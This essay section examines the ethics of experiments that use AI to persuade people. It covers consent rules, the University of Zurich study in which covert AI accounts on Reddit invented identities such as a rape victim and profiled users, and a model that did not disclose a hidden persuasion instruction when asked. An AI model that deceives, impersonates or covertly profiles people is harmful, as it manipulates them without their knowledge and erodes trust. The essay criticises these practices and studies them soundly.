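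In the United States, a federal regulation called the Common Rule covers federally funded research, and many universities apply it more widely. It exempts some low-risk studies from most of its requirements. The exemption that best fits chatbot experiments is for "benign behavioral interventions", which have to meet several conditions:

- Participants are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and the data collection.
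- The intervention is brief, harmless and painless, is unlikely to do lasting harm, and gives researchers no reason to expect offence or embarrassment.
- Researchers collect only spoken or written responses or recordings, and either keep people unidentifiable, collect nothing that could damage them if it leaked, or have a board check their privacy protections.
- Researchers may mislead people about the study's purpose only if those people have agreed beforehand to be kept unaware or misled.

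One of the regulation's examples is dividing a small sum of money with someone else, as in the dictator game. A ten-minute chat with a polite bot usually qualifies too, but altering people's feeds for six months probably wouldn't count as brief.

A board can also waive consent. Sen and colleagues list four conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk, which means roughly the risks of everyday life.
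2. The waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare.
3. Researchers could not practicably do the study without it.
4. Where appropriate, people receive further information afterwards.

The current regulation adds that researchers who want to use identifiable private information must show that they could not practicably do without it.

These rules concern risks to participants. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. A board that follows the rule closely has little reason to ask whether an experiment might damage an online community or make life harder for the group that participants learn to dislike.

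### European rules on data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data on political opinions, ethnic origin and religion, which nearly every study in this field collects. To use such data, researchers need explicit consent or another legal basis, such as a national law that permits research with safeguards. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that the protection also covers data that reveal these traits indirectly, so a list of the accounts someone follows may be protected in the same way as their answer to a question about how they vote. Researchers who obtain data about people from someone else must normally inform those people, unless that would take disproportionate effort.

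Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, helps researchers. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Since October 2025 they have been able to apply for non-public data, and the European Commission's examples include the results of platforms' own tests of new features. But the law does not let researchers order a test. If a platform tested a new ranking and measured only clicks, researchers could not go back and ask users whether they trusted the other party.

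### The University of Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the experiment was one of four in a proposal that an ethics committee at the University of Zurich received in April 2024. The four studies concerned AI's potential to reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse".

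The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the advice was not legally binding and that the researchers did not follow it.

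*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the accounts worked. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model judged them in a tournament, and the accounts posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some came from a model trained on comments that had previously changed minds in the forum, and some were personalized. For these, a model read the user's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. Its instructions were not to worry about ethics or privacy, and they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

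Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI also claimed an invented identity in 657 of the 1,532 comments in the public archive (43%). The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers who ran the experiment said they had checked every comment for harm, so they must have judged these acceptable.

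The researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. The moderators had already complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that publication was outside its control, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks "minimal". It had given the principal investigator a formal warning. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. This leaves it unclear who was supposed to supervise them.

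Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". The researchers had at first defended breaking the forum's rules, arguing that the question was so important to society. They then apologized, decided not to publish and gave up their dataset. The university promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. Zurich's data protection commissioner expressed concern about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation when Swissinfo reported on the case.

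According to The Decoder, an unpublished draft reported that users awarded the personalized comments a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed view, 18% of the time, the highest rate of any comment type. Even if published, the results would have revealed little about trust between groups, because a delta does not show that a user thinks better of political opponents. Some users may also have changed their minds because of made-up personal experiences.

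The experiment may well have reduced trust in the forum. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether its users would still believe they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The study was meant to help reduce polarisation, but it may have damaged a forum that was already doing so, one of the few places where people go looking for someone who disagrees with them.

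The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. But other teams have studied AI persuasion without experimenting on people without their consent. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people agreed to be in a study but were not told whether their partner was human or AI. An Oxford committee and a board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the experiments. Researchers can use these methods to compare human and AI persuaders, though not in a natural setting.

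### Facebook's experiment on moods

The best-known earlier controversy of this kind concerned *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). In an experiment on 689,003 people over a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts by friends from some users and some of the negative posts from others. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower.

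The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's terms of use as consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent and participants' inability to opt out.

The Zurich experiment was the more serious breach. Facebook chose among real posts from users' friends, whereas the Zurich researchers invented people and profiled the users they replied to. A board might have waived consent for the Facebook study on grounds of minimal risk, but it would probably have required the company to tell users afterwards. Neither experiment had approval from an independent board with the power to stop it, because Cornell's board did not review Facebook's experiment and Zurich's committee could only advise.

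### How other experiments handled the same problems

Consent does not require researchers to tell people everything. The table compares what six experiments disclosed and the main risk in each.

| Experiment | Consent | What people did not know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, on Reddit | None | That they were in a study and arguing with an AI | Deception, profiling, damage to the forum |
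| Facebook, on moods | Terms of use only | That they were in a study | Lower mood |
| Stray and colleagues | Informed | Which ranking they had | Exposure of private data |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Informed | How their feed had changed | More hostility in one group |
| Velez and colleagues | Informed, with a warning about persuasion | Which policy the assistant would promote or oppose | A changed opinion they had not noticed |
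| Sahab and colleagues | Informed, at three points | The hypothesis | Ethnic conflict |

The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on X is unusual because the researchers deliberately did something they expected to be harmful. They added hostile posts to some people's feeds, which made those people angrier, sadder and colder toward the other party. The risk was limited because the posts were real, the treatment lasted a week, and hostile posts already made up about a tenth of what people saw. Jeffrey Hancock, who co-wrote the Facebook study, also worked on this one, and this time participants gave informed consent.

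In the eight-week assistant experiment, Velez and colleagues told participants beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information. The review boards at Yale and Columbia both judged the study exempt. The paper does not name the exemption, and eight weeks of covert argument seems hard to fit under one that requires brief interventions. Perhaps the boards considered how short and mild each argument was.

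Privacy may have been the greater risk. The researchers had a dashboard that showed transcripts of participants' everyday conversations and automatic alerts for sensitive or unsafe exchanges. The alerts let them respond if someone was in danger, but required software to scan everything participants typed. The hidden instruction also raises a question about honesty. In simulated conversations before the launch, one of the two models did not disclose it even when asked about it.

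Even studies with clearly harmful content can be exempt. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories, and MIT's committee judged the research exempt. The consent form warned that information might be inaccurate, and everyone who had heard the false claims went through a corrective debriefing. This safeguard suits false beliefs better than hostility, because a participant who spent a week reading real insults from real people has no false belief for researchers to correct.

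### People who never agreed to take part

Nearly every feed experiment affects people who did not sign a consent form. Stray and colleagues had approval from Berkeley's review board and consent from their participants, but they collected the 196 million items those participants saw, about 21,000 per person, and other people wrote most of those items. Many posts on X and Reddit are public, but a Facebook feed also contains posts that people meant only for their friends.

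Research on public posts can also raise ethical objections. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British study of Reddit posts about being diagnosed with schizophrenia. The researchers had anonymized the posts, but members of the forum objected that nobody had asked their permission and that readers might still identify the writers. The journal eventually retracted the paper.

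Authors also lose readers when researchers demote their posts. On X, demotion hid about 15 hostile posts a day from each participant who received it. If half of the 727 people in the experiment received it, hostile posts lost about 38,000 views over the week (364 people × 15 posts × 7 days). This loss is trivial when spread over many accounts. But a platform that demoted posts for everyone could end a commentator's career, so there is reason to consult authors before a launch, though little reason to do so before an experiment.

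If a participant tests an AI rewriter in their own messaging app, friends and colleagues who may not have agreed to the study receive text that a model helped write. They may also reply with private information, which the model then reads. Researchers could include only pairs who both consent, but then they would learn little about how the tool affects conversations with strangers or opponents.

Members of the outgroup are at risk even if they never meet a participant. If a bot playing a Muslim or a Republican gives a false picture of the group, real Muslims or Republicans bear the consequences. Sen and colleagues compare such studies to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, where researchers must also prevent the infection from spreading to others. By that standard, a team that makes people more hostile should check whether those people then write more hostile posts,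 and should use the smallest dose that can answer the question. The two goals can conflict, because a smaller dose usually has a smaller effect, and detecting it requires exposing more people.

### Studies in violent conflicts

When groups are killing each other, a leaked answer can be far more dangerous than an unpleasant post. Sahab and colleagues had approval from Kyoto University for their experiment in Afghanistan, but they could not seek it from a local committee because Japan did not recognize the Taliban government. A local committee might have known more about the dangers there, but it would have answered to a government that was a party to the conflict. Afghan researchers on the team supplied some of the local knowledge.

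The researchers labelled the AI clearly and explained it to participants by phone. Participants did not know one another's names. But because the researchers had recruited people by ethnicity and phoned them individually, someone had to hold a list linking phone numbers to ethnic groups. The first discussion was about Afghanistan's frozen assets, a sensitive subject under the Taliban.

The $30 payment was also large for the country, at about a month's economic output per person. The participants were graduates and probably better off than most people there, but a payment that large can persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise avoid.

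The control group may also be at risk. Sahab and colleagues cite earlier research in Afghanistan suggesting that unsupervised contact can worsen anxiety and stereotypes. They still had to put 32 people in groups without a facilitator to estimate the chatbot's effect. Average prejudice in those groups rose, though probably partly by chance. Researchers in places like Afghanistan could plan to stop discussions that turn hostile and to offer the control group a facilitated discussion afterwards.

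### How the rules change the results

Consent requirements restrict studies to volunteers, who differ from everyone else. The table compares the voters Velez and colleagues invited by email with those they randomized.

| | Invited | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Democrats | 43.1% | 51.5% |
| Registered Republicans | 26.3% | 16.4% |
| Voted in 2022 | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Black (Florida only) | 11.0% | 6.4% |

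Researchers can correct for differences like these by giving more weight to underrepresented people, and the correction may be small. Suppose a treatment warms Democrats by 2 degrees and Republicans by 1. Among Democrats and Republicans together, the average effect would be 1.76 degrees in the randomized sample and 1.62 among those invited. Researchers cannot use weighting to correct for traits they have not measured, such as trust in universities. People who distrust universities rarely volunteer for their studies, and they may also react differently to an AI that speaks well of their opponents.

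All of Velez and colleagues' participants had read the warning about persuasion, so the comparison between groups is fair. But it measures how covert persuasion affects people who have been told to expect some persuasion, and the effect may be smaller than it would be on people who haven't. Researchers could measure the difference by randomizing how specific the warning is, as long as everyone knows they are in a study and agrees to possible deception.

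A ban on harmful treatments forces researchers to guess at harms from the benefits of doing the opposite. The experiment on X shows how far off such a guess might be. Demotion reduced exposure to hostile posts by 91% and warmed people by 2.11 degrees. If the effect were proportional to exposure, raising exposure by 23% should cool people by:

*2.11 × 23 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.53 degrees*

The measured cooling was 2.48 degrees, almost five times the guess of 0.53. The margin of error is wide enough to include 0.53, so the guess could still be right, but researchers could check it only by running the potentially harmful treatment. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers no such check because all five of its rankings were supposed to be beneficial.

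Researchers can instead observe what happens when platforms or governments do something harmful on their own. This avoids the ethical problem, but the findings come too late to help the people harmed, and researchers again face the difficulties of studying events without a control group, as in the study of Reddit before and after ChatGPT's launch.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues find the same conflict across social media research. Experiments inside live platforms are the most realistic but do worse on consent and legal compliance, while surveys and simulated platforms have the opposite strengths. This is partly because researchers who build their own setting have to recruit people for it, and can ask for consent when they do.

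### Stricter rules or looser ones

Those who want stricter rules can point out that an advisory committee saw the problems with the Zurich researchers' study in advance but could not act on them. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission in the Swiss canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the issue was larger than deception, because the researchers had wilfully broken rules on which a community had built its trust. Scandals also harm later research, because people who suspect that any online stranger may be a university's bot will be less willing to join studies and will behave less naturally when they do.

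The argument for looser rules is that if universities must meet much stricter standards than companies, the public learns less about AI's effects while users are no better protected from them. Condom-Tibau and colleagues note that platforms routinely experiment on users without telling them and usually keep the methods and results secret. Propagandists also work without ethics review. For short, harmless chats with consenting adults, full board review would add delay and protect almost nobody.

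That is a good argument for approving low-risk studies quickly and for opening companies' experiments to outsiders. It does not justify covert experiments like the one on Reddit, because researchers are not entitled to deceive people just because companies do. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement by Sarah Gilbert, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, likewise calls the Zurich study unethical but defends experiments in general.

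On r/ChangeMyView, the obvious alternative was to ask the community first. Its moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand, and the forum had taken part in many studies. They might have refused this one, since the forum bans AI-generated comments. But researchers could have proposed a version in which members signed up knowing that some replies over the next few months would come from an AI. The AI would have invented no identities, and everyone would have learned afterwards which replies it had written. Members would have been more suspicious than usual, so the AI would probably have changed fewer minds. But results from suspicious members will become more realistic as more people come to expect AI-written replies online.
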